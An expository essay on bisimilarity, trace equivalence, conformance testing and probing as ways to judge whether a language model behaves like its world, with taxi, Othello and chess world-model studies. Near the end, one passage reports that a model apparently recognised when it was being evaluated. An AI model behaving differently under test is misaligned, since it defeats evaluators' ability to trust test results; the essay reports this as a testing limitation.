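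Replacing hidden states with belief states turns any world with hidden choices into one where tokens fix states. Caltais describes the version without probabilities, in which sets of possible states become single states. Two systems are trace equivalent exactly when their converted versions are bisimilar. In the early world, using belief states merges H and T into the belief "half H, half T", which leads to B or C with equal probability. The result is the late world with its states renamed.

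A language model already has this form, since the next token determines its next state. A model that predicts the early world's texts perfectly is, when sampled, bisimilar to the late world but not to the early world that supplied its training data. Perfect prediction makes a model bisimilar to its world's belief states, but not always to the world itself.

Which of the two equivalences is stricter also depends on what a trace records. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, first consider worlds in which the trace lists the name of every state visited, along with the rewards an agent receives. There, trace equivalence is stricter than bisimilarity, because two identical parts of a world count as different if their states have different names. When the trace records only which states give the same rewards, bisimilarity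 is stricter, as usual. Their example separating the two is again an early choice and a late one.

### Each equivalence has its observer

Trace equivalence and bisimilarity are the two ends of a range of equivalences. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven of them for processes without probabilities, and the full version, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, distinguishes fifteen. Van Glabbeek imagines the process inside a black box with a display that shows the current action. Most of the equivalences correspond to an observer with particular controls on the box, and two processes are equivalent if that observer could make the same observations on both.

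| What the observer can do | Equivalence |
|---|---|
| Watch the actions on the display | Trace |
| Also see when the process has stopped | Completed trace |
| Also block chosen actions and see whether the process stalls | Failure |
| Also see, after a stall, which actions were possible | Readiness |
| Watch the actions and copy the process at any moment | Simulation |
| Copy the process and see which actions are possible | Ready simulation |
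| Copy the process and make sure that every possible step occurs in some copy | Bisimilarity |

The observers in this list can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, because copying alone reveals some differences that blocking misses, and vice versa. Removing the probabilities from the coin worlds gives two processes that most of these observers can tell apart. One process settles during "a" whether "b" or "c" will follow, and the other leaves both possible until "a" is over. An observer who only watches sees "ab" or "ac" from either. If the observer blocks "c", the first process sometimes stalls after "a", but the second always continues with "b".

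The Hennessy-Milner theorem describes the strongest observer in logic. The formulas are built from "true" using "and", "not" and ⟨x⟩φ, which means that the process can perform x and reach a state where φ holds. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true and ⟨c⟩true) holds for the process that leaves both options open and fails for the other. The formula ⟨a⟩(not ⟨b⟩true) fails for the first process and holds for the second. As van Glabbeek recounts, Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner proved that if each state has only finitely many possible steps, two processes are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas.

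Each part of the logic corresponds to something the observer can do. A trace is a chain such as ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩true. "And" requires copying, because the observer must check two things from the same state. "Not" requires a guarantee that the observer hasn't missed any possible step. Milner obtained this guarantee by assuming that the weather determines which step a process takes, that there are finitely many kinds of weather, and that the observer controls them. Van Glabbeek reports that critics found this power unrealistic. They also objected that it reveals more than bisimilarity needs, since the observer could learn which weather produces which step.

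Kim Larsen and Arne Skou assigned probabilities to the steps a process can take. If every possible step has at least some fixed minimum probability, an observer who repeats an experiment often enough from the same state can be almost certain of having seen every step. *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) uses a simpler version of Larsen and Skou's tests. A test can stop and succeed, perform an action and continue, or copy the process and run one test on each copy. The probability that both copies pass is the product of their separate probabilities. For processes with finitely many states, Deng and Feng prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability.

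These tests separate the two coin worlds. Suppose an observer copies each world just after "a" and lets both copies continue. In the early world the coin has already landed, so the probability that both copies emit "b" is 1/2. In the late world each copy tosses its own coin, so the probability is 1/4. With ten copies, the probabilities that all emit "b" are 1/2 and 1/1,024.

To see why copies help, let p be the probability that the next token is "b", given the hidden state after "a". In the early world p is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the late world it is always 1/2. Single runs reveal only the average of p, which is 1/2 in both worlds. Experiments with m copies reveal the average of p^m, which is 1/2 in the early world and 1/2^m in the late one. Deng and Feng's proof uses the same idea. They construct a test that different classes of states pass with different probabilities, and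 repeating it on more copies gives enough linear equations to determine how often the process reaches each class.

### What counts as a copy

The figure of 1/4 assumes that the copies toss separate coins. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) considers copies that share the same tosses. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a world with hidden states in which an agent acts and receives observations. Armstrong calls two such worlds equivalent if no single agent can tell them apart. They are counterfactually equivalent if even several agents in the same world cannot tell them apart by comparing observations. In this comparison, agents who take the same action in the same state at the same time see the same result.

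Under this rule, both copies of the late world emit "b" with probability 1/2, just as in the early world. Armstrong proves more generally that, for any finite number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to one in which all the randomness is in the initial state. In the proof, that initial state specifies what would happen for every state, action and turn. In an example with five states, two actions and a single turn, this construction gives 488,281,250 states, although eight are enough. Observers whose copies get the same chance outcomes therefore can never learn when a chance event took place.

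Two users who share a machine can still learn how the outcomes of different actions are correlated. The one-coin and two-coin machines from the previous section behave identically for any single user. But if one user chooses "left" while the other chooses "right", they always see the same bit on the one-coin machine and see different bits half the time on the two-coin machine. Kwiatkowska and Norman's tests work similarly. They allow copies only if each copy receives a different first action, so that the copies represent one run under different conditions. No test can then repeat the same experiment on two copies, and the early and late coins pass every test with the same probability.

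A language model allows the stronger kind of copying. We can give it the prefix "a" a thousand times and sample a new continuation each time, and a perfect model will produce "b" in about 500 of them. The world behind its data usually can't be copied this way. A written text has one continuation, and nobody can return its writer to the state of mind they were in after writing the first half.

Rerunning a model from the same prefix measures the probabilities it assigns to what comes next, but doesn't show whether the outcome was already fixed in the world. For example, an author may choose the culprit of a detective story before writing the first page or on reaching the last chapter. If the earlier chapters would read the same either way, repeatedly sampling the last chapter from a good model will produce different culprits in both cases.

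### Three comparisons between a model and its environment

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* examines which notion of equivalence should relate the brain's model to the environment. It treats both as POMDPs with the same actions and observations. In state s, the probability of observation o is p(o | s), and action a leads to state t with probability p(t | s, a).

The first comparison goes state by state. A state s of the environment and a state s′ of the model are equivalent if

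p(o | s) = p(o | s′) for every observation o,

and if, for every action, they have the same total probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. This is the form of bisimilarity that separates the coin worlds. The paper finds it too strict because it requires the model's hidden states to change with the same probabilities as the environment's, even after equivalent states have been merged. Some proponents of predictive processing want to allow "action-oriented" models, which serve an agent's goals without reproducing how the environment really works. That reason depends on which models one wants to allow, but the coin worlds provide an independent one. The first comparison rejects the late world as a model of the early world, although its predictions are never wrong.

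The second comparison replaces states with beliefs, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Two beliefs z and z′ are equivalent if every action gives them the same total probability of moving into each class of equivalent beliefs. This definition averages over the observations, so the resulting system has no outputs and the comparison is trivial. If all the beliefs of both systems are put into one class, each belief moves into that class with probability 1, so the condition holds and any model is equivalent to any environment. Markov chains without outputs had the same defect. The paper considers making the states or the rewards visible, but visible states would have to be the same in both systems, and predictive processing does not usually use rewards.

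The third comparison, which the paper prefers, uses distributions over hidden states and keeps the observations. If w gives the probability of each hidden state, the probability of an observation is the average

p(o | w) = Σ_s w(s) p(o | s).

An action a turns w into a new distribution, in which state t has probability Σ_s w(s) p(t | s, a). Two distributions w and w′ are equivalent if they give every observation the same probability and if every action turns them into equivalent distributions. The two coin worlds are equivalent by this definition. After the first step, one world is in H or T with probability 1/2 each and the other is certainly in A, but both emit "a". After the second step, both worlds are in B or C with probability 1/2 each.

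However, the third comparison is too weak for language models because it never updates the distributions on what the agent has observed. The broken display described earlier shows "on" forever or "off" forever with equal probability. If another display chooses between "on" and "off" by a new fair coin toss at every step, both show "on" with probability 1/2 at each step, so the third comparison treats them as equivalent. But the probability of seeing "on" at both of the first two steps is 1/2 for the broken display and 1/4 for the other. A language model that did not distinguish them would predict badly from the second token onwards.

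Castro and colleagues define a comparison that avoids both problems. Two beliefs are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to rewards and observations, and if each observation leads them to equivalent beliefs. Castro and colleagues prove that two beliefs are equivalent in this sense exactly when they give the same probability to every sequence of rewards and observations. They also show that the comparison must track which observation leads to which next belief. For example, suppose one world produces "13" or "24" with equal chance, and another produces "14" or "23" with equal chance. In both worlds, the first digit is equally likely to be "1" or "2", and the next state is equally likely to lead to "3" or "4". Checking these probabilities separately reveals no difference, even though the two worlds never produce the same string.

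### Does a good predictor have to copy its environment?

On the structural view, a good predictive model mirrors its environment, which can include causal as well as statistical structure. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* attributes this view to the philosophers Jakob Hohwy, Alex Kiefer and Paweł Gładziejewski, among others, but concludes that a model can leave out causal structure and be much simpler than its environment, as long as its predictions match.

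The case for structural similarity starts from the fact that a model that is wrong in a relevant way will keep producing prediction errors, which an agent can use to revise it. This pressure to revise ends when the errors end. In the early world, a model with the single state A makes no errors that would lead the agent to add separate states for heads and tails.

Suppose a network has learned the coin texts perfectly and has one internal state for "a seen". On the behavioural view, it is a fully adequate model of either world. On the structural view, it is faithful to the late world but not to the early one, because it has no counterparts of H and T. Its weights could be identical in both cases, so judging its structural faithfulness requires evidence about the world that the texts do not contain. One can avoid this difficulty by asking whether the network is faithful to the world's belief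 states, which researchers have measured in trained networks. But that faithfulness would not show that the network has copied the world's causes.

A richer interface would bring the two views closer together. For example, if the early world emitted "heads" or "tails" before "a", the texts would record the toss, and a perfect predictor would have to distinguish H from T.

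## Can testing show that a language model behaves like its world?

A finite set of tests can prove that a machine behaves exactly like its world, but only if the tester knows an upper limit on how many states the machine could have. For a language model, any realistic limit makes the set too large to run. Tests can reveal faults in a language model and help estimate how common they are, but they can't show that the model has none.

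### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an engineer has a sealed box with the lamp's inputs and display, and knows that the box has at most two states. The three runs "press press", "press wait" and "wait" are enough to determine whether it behaves like the lamp. If the display starts at "off" and shows "on" after the first press, the box must have one "off" state and one "on" state. The other observations show where each input leads from each state, and nothing else about the box can affect its display.

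Vasilevskii and Chow independently found the general procedure, the W-method, which Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe for machines that accept or reject words. The tester starts with a specification, a minimal machine that has the desired behaviour, and needs two sets of words. The state cover C contains the empty word and, for each state of the specification, a word that leads there. The characterisation set W contains the empty word and, for any two states, a word that one of them accepts and the other rejects. If Σ is the set of inputs, the test suite is

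T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W,

which means every word from C, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, followed by a word from W. If a box passes every test and has at most k more states than the specification, it gives the right answer on all words.

The words in C must lead to at least as many different states of the box as the specification has, because the words from W distinguish those states. At most k other states remain, so every state that the box can reach is within k steps of a state reached by a word in C. Adding one more input covers each step out of each state, and the words from W are then used to check where that step leads.

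Kocsis and colleagues give the example of a four-state machine that accepts a word over the letters a and b if its second-to-last letter is a. The words ε (the empty word), a, aa and ab reach its four states. Two of the states accept and two reject, and adding the letter a separates the states within each pair, so W contains just ε and a. For k = 0 the suite has 14 different words, none longer than four letters, and the answers to them determine a four-state machine's answers to infinitely many other words.

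The arbitrary inputs in the middle make the number of runs grow exponentially with the number of extra states. For the lamp, an engineer who reads the display after every token needs 3 × 2^k runs to allow for k extra states, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and about three million for twenty. The defective counter that sticks at 1,000 has 1,001 states, 999 more than the lamp. A suite that catches every fault in a machine of that size takes about 10^301 runs. A single run of 1,001 presses would expose this counter, but the engineer would have to know to try it.

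Test suites built by other methods also grow exponentially. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the box, and the exponential factor as unavoidable. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case length of a suite as proportional to p^(m−n+1) n³, where n is the number of states in the specification, m is the maximum number in the box and p is the number of possible inputs. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a machine can double the number of extra states, according to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024). One 16-bit number among a network's activations has 65,536 possible values, and the number of runs needed to test a lamp-like box with that many states would have nearly 20,000 digits. The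 2024 paper also shows that standard suites catch the faults of some machines much larger than the suites were designed for, but looking deeper still takes exponentially more runs.

A tester could instead try every history up to a fixed length. That works for short lamp streams, but for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens.

If neither the number of states nor the length of inputs is limited, no finite test suite can show that a model behaves like its world. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) makes this point for machines in general. If the longest test has N tokens, a counter that counts correctly for N presses and then stops counting will pass every test.

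### Extracting an automaton from a network

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a machine without a specification, using answers to two kinds of query. A membership query returns what the unknown machine outputs after a given word. An equivalence query submits a complete candidate machine and returns either "correct" or a word on which the candidate fails. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) explains how L* keeps the membership answers in an observation table, with a row for each word and a column for each continuation. The algorithm treats two words with identical rows as leading to the same state.

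For the lamp, L* first queries the empty word, "press" and "wait", using only the empty continuation. The answers are "off", "on" and "off". Since the row for "press" is new, L* adds a second state and queries "press press" and "press wait". The answers, "off" and "on", match existing rows, so every step now leads to a known state. After these five membership queries, L* builds the two-state machine as its hypothesis.

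If the box contained the defective counter, it would give the same five answers, and L* would make the same proposal. Only the equivalence query could reveal the mistake, by returning a word with at least 1,001 presses. Given correct replies to both kinds of query, L* finds the minimal machine in time polynomial in its number of states. Membership queries to a neural network are easy to answer by running the network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that equivalence queries are generally intractable.

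In the 2017 paper, Weiss and colleagues found a partial way round this problem for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and summarise the past in a fixed-length list of activations. Their method divides the space of activations into regions, treats each region as a state, and uses one sampled activation in each region to determine where every input leads. This gives a second, rough machine. When it disagrees with L*'s proposal on a word, the method checks the network's answer. If L*'s proposal is wrong, the word is a counterexample for L*; otherwise, the regions are too coarse and need splitting. The 2024 paper applies the approach to transformers.

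Even when the proposal and the rough machine agree, both may be wrong about the network, since each is an approximation. Kocsis and colleagues explain that another common way to answer equivalence queries is to run a test suite of the kind described above. This again requires a limit on the number of states. An extracted automaton is therefore a hypothesis about the network, but a useful one, because it gives a definite prediction of what the network will do on untested inputs.

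### How small errors add up

Instead of asking whether two systems match exactly, a tester can ask how far apart they are. A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a distance between 0 and 1, with 0 for bisimilar states. For machines like the lamp, the distance d(x, y) is 1 if x and y have different outputs, and otherwise

d(x, y) = c · max_i d(next(x, i), next(y, i)),

where c is a discount factor, at most 1. (If c is 1, the metric is the smallest solution.) If the earliest visible difference comes after n tokens, the distance is c^n.

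When c is 0.99, the defective counter is at distance 0.99^1001, or about 0.00004, from the lamp. When c is 1, the distance is 1, the largest possible, because a difference then counts in full no matter when it appears (*Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, 2016). *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (2008) calls the difference between discounted and undiscounted distances fundamental. For example, counters that stick at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on get closer and closer to the lamp under any fixed discount below 1, but without a discount they all stay at distance 1.

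If the next state is random, the metric compares distributions over next states using the Kantorovich distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *A behavioural pseudometric for continuous-time Markov processes* (2025) restates the standard definition, in which the distance between two states is c times the Kantorovich distance between their next-state distributions, and that Kantorovich distance is computed from the same metric.

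Suppose a model of the lamp is perfect except that, at each token, its display has a 0.001 chance of going blank forever. Let D be its distance from the lamp while it still works. A blank display is at distance 1, so D = c(0.001 + 0.999D), which gives

D = 0.001c / (1 − 0.999c).

This is about 0.009 for c = 0.9, 0.09 for c = 0.99 and 1 for c = 1. The choice of c determines how long the model has to work correctly. At c = 0.99, the weight of a difference halves every 69 steps.

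The probability that this display survives n tokens is 0.999^n, which is 90% for 100 tokens and 37% for 1,000. Likewise, a language model whose steps are each valid with probability 99.9% produces a fully valid 1,000-step sequence about 37% of the time. To get 99% of such sequences right, it would need an error rate of about one step in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) gave six language models a grid of about 256 cells, explicit rules and a list of changes, and asked for the complete final grid. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 95% of grids exactly right after one change and 13% after 64. If its errors had been independent, it would have got under 4% right after 64 changes. One likely reason for the difference is that some tasks were much easier than others. On the longer lists, the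 model got 79 of 96 grids right when the changes relabelled connected regions, but only 17 of 96 when they grew or eroded them. Later changes can also overwrite an earlier mistake.

Exact match, like bisimilarity, does not measure how large an error is. Two other models in the study, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, had similar exact-match scores after eight changes. On the grids that both got wrong, the median number of incorrect cells was 14 for Kimi and 67 for MiniMax.

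### The Myhill-Nerode boundary

Many tests of world models check, at each step, whether the model's most likely next token is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model which always allows exactly the legal next tokens also allows exactly the legal sequences. But a model can be nearly perfect on next tokens and encode almost nothing about the world. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the model gives each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the earlier moves. If each column has room for 1,000 disks, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

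Looking at longer continuations solves this problem. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states of a minimal machine, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. For states q₁ and q₂, Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary as the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both.

On a smaller board with two columns, A and B, that hold three disks each, the moves AAB leave room for one more disk in A and two in B. The moves ABB leave room for two in A and one in B. Both columns are open in both positions, so a test of the next move can't distinguish them. The boundary from the first position to the second consists of BB, ABB and BAB, since each puts two more disks into B and at most one into A.

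The model also has a boundary, which is the set of shortest continuations it accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is legal after the first prefix and illegal after the second. The distinction test applies both measures to prefixes that lead to different states. The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as AB and BA. No continuation should separate them, so the model scores 1 if its boundary is empty and 0 if not.

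Here is how three simple models do on the small board, for continuations of up to four moves.

| Model | Compression (AB, BA) | Distinction recall (AAB, ABB) | Distinction precision (AAB, ABB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every move | 1 | 0 | no boundary |
| Tracks column B, treats A as bottomless | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rejects any repeat of the last move | 0 | 0 | no boundary |

The second model's boundary contains the three correct continuations and also AABB, ABAB and BAAB, which put two disks into the single space left in A. With the prefixes in the opposite order, its recall would be 0, because it never detects that A is full. The first model has a perfect compression score because it ignores its input, so a compression score means little without a distinction score.

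### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". A state combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

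The structural scores gave reason to doubt that the three models had learned the city's layout, even though they planned routes well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
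| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model shows most clearly why longer continuations matter. Its compression score is 100% when the test covers only the next turn, but 50% when it covers whole continuations.

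These scores depend on the rule for deciding whether a model accepts a turn. A trained language model gives almost every token some probability, so if any nonzero probability counted, it would accept almost everything. Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted if its probability is above 0.01. This threshold separates probabilities of 0.009 and 0.011 but treats 0.011 and 0.9 alike. In a smaller set of runs, the random-walk model's compression score rose from 0.16 at a threshold of 0.1 to 0.99 at one in a million, but at the lowest threshold its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it accepted nearly everything. No threshold they tried gave high scores on every measure, and rules based on a token's rank led to the same conclusion. The finding that the models are imperfect is therefore robust, but a score such as 0.50 means little without its threshold.

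The compression test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations of one prefix, and every token in them must clear the threshold after the other prefix. If the continuations average 50 tokens and each token has an independent 0.1% chance of falling short, a pair of prefixes passes 22% of the time.

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map for each model from 6,400 routes it produced. Their algorithm keeps Manhattan's intersections fixed and follows real streets wherever it can. When a route takes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds a street that makes as much of the rest of the route as possible valid. The random-walk model's map contained streets that run in a different direction from their label and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they randomly corrupted turns in valid routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was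 much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not like random corruptions. However, this doesn't establish that the network contains an incorrect map, because a driver with a perfect map who is mistaken about where they are would also try to take streets that don't exist.

The errors led to invalid routes when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns at random reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model's routes were still valid 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced at random, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. When three quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

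### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests distinguish two transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The models had looked similar on earlier tests, but Vafa and colleagues found that the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. Experts avoid most legal moves because those moves are bad, so a model can learn to imitate expert games without learning what the rules allow.

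Vafa and colleagues tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and the model judges whether a further statement is possible. For the compression score, a model failed on a pair of descriptions of the same state if it judged any of up to five further statements differently. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Compression scores for the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. A model that misjudged 16% of statements, independently of how the situation had been described, would have about the same compression score as GPT-4. So we can't tell from the low score alone whether GPT-4 had an incoherent model of the puzzle or made frequent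 careless errors.

### Later tests

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeat of the taxi experiment with random walks and six passes through the training data instead of one. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. The researchers also trained a transformer to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token, which rewards a consistent rule for updating its state. Its compression score was 0.71, and 95% of its routes were valid with the same rate of detours.

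Training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead raised the detour score to 95% but left compression at 0.64. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens improved compression and that an additional training technique improved it further. Its detour test is much milder because it replaces each turn with a probability of only 1%.

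Chess has far more positions than a street map, but its rules are just as definite. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested whether any was sound, meaning that the move it chooses is legal after every legal history. Soundness depends only on the chosen move, so the test doesn't need the probability threshold, which they criticise as ad hoc. Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the rules, since a sound model may leave out most legal moves.

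Models with large training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent play against each model, starting from 1,000 openings. One of these models, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the model's own preferred moves, 67% when the opponent played at random, and 97% when the opponent always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Vafa's adversarial detours, which choose the model's least likely legal move, were generally about as effective as random play at exposing errors, so a model can do well against them and still have serious faults.

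*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a more gradual score for chess. A language model writes down the position after a series of moves, and the score compares the legal continuations from that position with those from the true one. The score therefore penalizes a misplaced piece more if it changes more of what can happen next. The comparison takes more computation as the continuations get longer.

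Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the taxi results most directly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they examined the activations of Vafa's random-walk model and could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also read the right intersection from both prefixes in each of 146 pairs from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, when the continuations led the model into unfamiliar situations where it no longer tracked the taxi's position.

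They checked this explanation by keeping 60 pairs of prefixes fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, although the model's activations still gave the right starting position for both prefixes in nearly every case. The compression test was therefore largely measuring the difficulty of the rest of the journey, although it was meant to compare two states.

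Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, which raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. Losing track of the current intersection therefore explains some of the model's failures, but many remained with the stronger signal. They found that a transformer early in training scored 0.404 on compression when only 1.8% of its routes stayed on real streets, much like the toy model that passes by accepting everything. When they retested the networks of Teoh and colleagues, the compression scores were 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for predicting activations, down from 0.65 and 0.71 in the earlier measurement. Retesting changed each score by more than the gap between the two training methods.

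The random-walk model is still not behaviourally equivalent to Manhattan. It takes illegal turns, and a homomorphism requires tracking one's position. Beckmann and colleagues dispute only the diagnosis that the model's map is incoherent. Their evidence gives that diagnosis more support for the two shortest-path models, where they could read only 13% and 17% of intersections that reliably.

### What the tests leave out

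Random testing can give a statistical guarantee. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time on inputs drawn the same way. The guarantee doesn't apply to inputs drawn differently, and training data usually cover only a small part of the histories a world allows.

In the taxi data, a typical training route starts nine moves from its destination, but the routes used to reconstruct the map start 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues looked at situations in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left. These make up 0.1% of the situations in ordinary routes and 5.4% of those in the longer test routes, where they account for 57% of the departures from real streets. A tester who sampled only from ordinary routes would almost never see these situations.

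The chess models had the same weakness. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest opponent succeeded against a model trained on 16 million human games in less than 40% of games that began with openings from the training data. After random openings of 10, 20 and 30 moves per player, it succeeded in 67%, 79% and 86% of games. Many of the models also became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. The rules of chess stay the same after that point, so these models had learned something that depends on the length of the game.

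A second gap is that general language models have read about tests and may recognise one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports signs that the model could tell when it was under evaluation. If a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested, passing more tests with those cues is no evidence of how it behaves on texts without them. The tester would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, but couldn't tell from a pass whether the model had recognised the test.

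## Can a bisimulation be found in a network's internal states?

Behavioural tests leave most inputs untried, so an engineer might look inside the network instead. For the lamp and the press counter, a relation pairing "off" with even numbers and "on" with odd numbers proved that the two agree on every stream, without running either. A similar relation between a network's activations and the states of its world would prove that they also agree on every stream, which testing can't do.

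Two systems are bisimilar if some such relation exists. Any network that exactly reproduces a deterministic world's behaviour has one, even if the network only stores its full history. Identifying a particular relation is a stronger result, because it specifies which activations correspond to which world states.

### Three checks on a relation

A reading r assigns a world state to each activation pattern h, and so defines a relation that pairs h with r(h). The reading check (the earlier requirement of state content) requires the reading to be right after each text. The update check (the earlier requirement of state dynamics) requires it to stay right after each update. The output check adds a third requirement, that the network's output at h equal the world's output in state r(h).

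The update and output checks together make up the definition of a bisimulation. The reading check ensures that the relation pairs the network with the right world state.

For the counter, simple arithmetic can check infinitely many pairs of states at once. Nobody has a comparable argument for a large trained network, so researchers test their readings of its internal states on samples of text. A relation that passes these tests is still unproven for texts outside the sample.

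A transformer keeps the activations for every earlier token and can use all of them when it processes a new one. Its full state is therefore the activations at every token so far, but a probe usually reads only those at the latest token.

### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for deciding whether a network contains a world model. They reject perfect performance as a criterion, because a program could use a lookup table to predict every position in noughts and crosses.

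Their definition involves five spaces. The world W produces data X through an observation function α. The network turns the data into activations Z through a function f₁, and the activations into outputs Y through f₂. The world model M is a simplified picture of the world, with one function φ₁ from W to M and another, g, from Z to M. The activations contain this world model if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

This equation describes a commuting diagram, in which two routes from W to M give the same result. One simplifies the world directly, and the other observes the world, runs the network and reads its activations. For the lamp, W is the physical device, α produces the record of presses and waits, and M contains only off and on. The function g is a reading, so the equation expresses the reading check.

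Without limits on the functions, every network would pass, because an analyst could choose any g and define φ₁ as whatever comes out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For example, g might have to be linear and φ₁ easy for a person to understand. Alignment maps, which connect activations to the variables of an algorithm, need similar limits.

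Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data, and "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the network's outputs. A linear reading of the lamp's state counts as learned, because whether the number of presses is odd or even is not a linear function of the tokens, but it isn't emergent, because the display already shows the state. As a control, researchers can also replace f₁ with a random function of the same kind. If a simple probe works as well on the random function's output, training has added little.

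A world model may also be causal. In the strongest case, M determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. More often, M determines one aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network trained to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed that neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another, although the neuron didn't determine the next character.

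On ordinary texts, the causal equation amounts to the output check, and a network can satisfy it without using M. For example, the earlier network that stores the lamp's state in an idle unit satisfies it on every stream. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest also testing the equation on activations that no input produces. They leave the effects of actions on states to future work, so their criteria do not include the update check.

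### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board position, but finding that position requires working out all the flips.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its input was only the moves, never the board, yet its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the transformer's internal activations. Probes that were small nonlinear networks had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained transformer. Linear probes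 had error rates above 20% at every layer.

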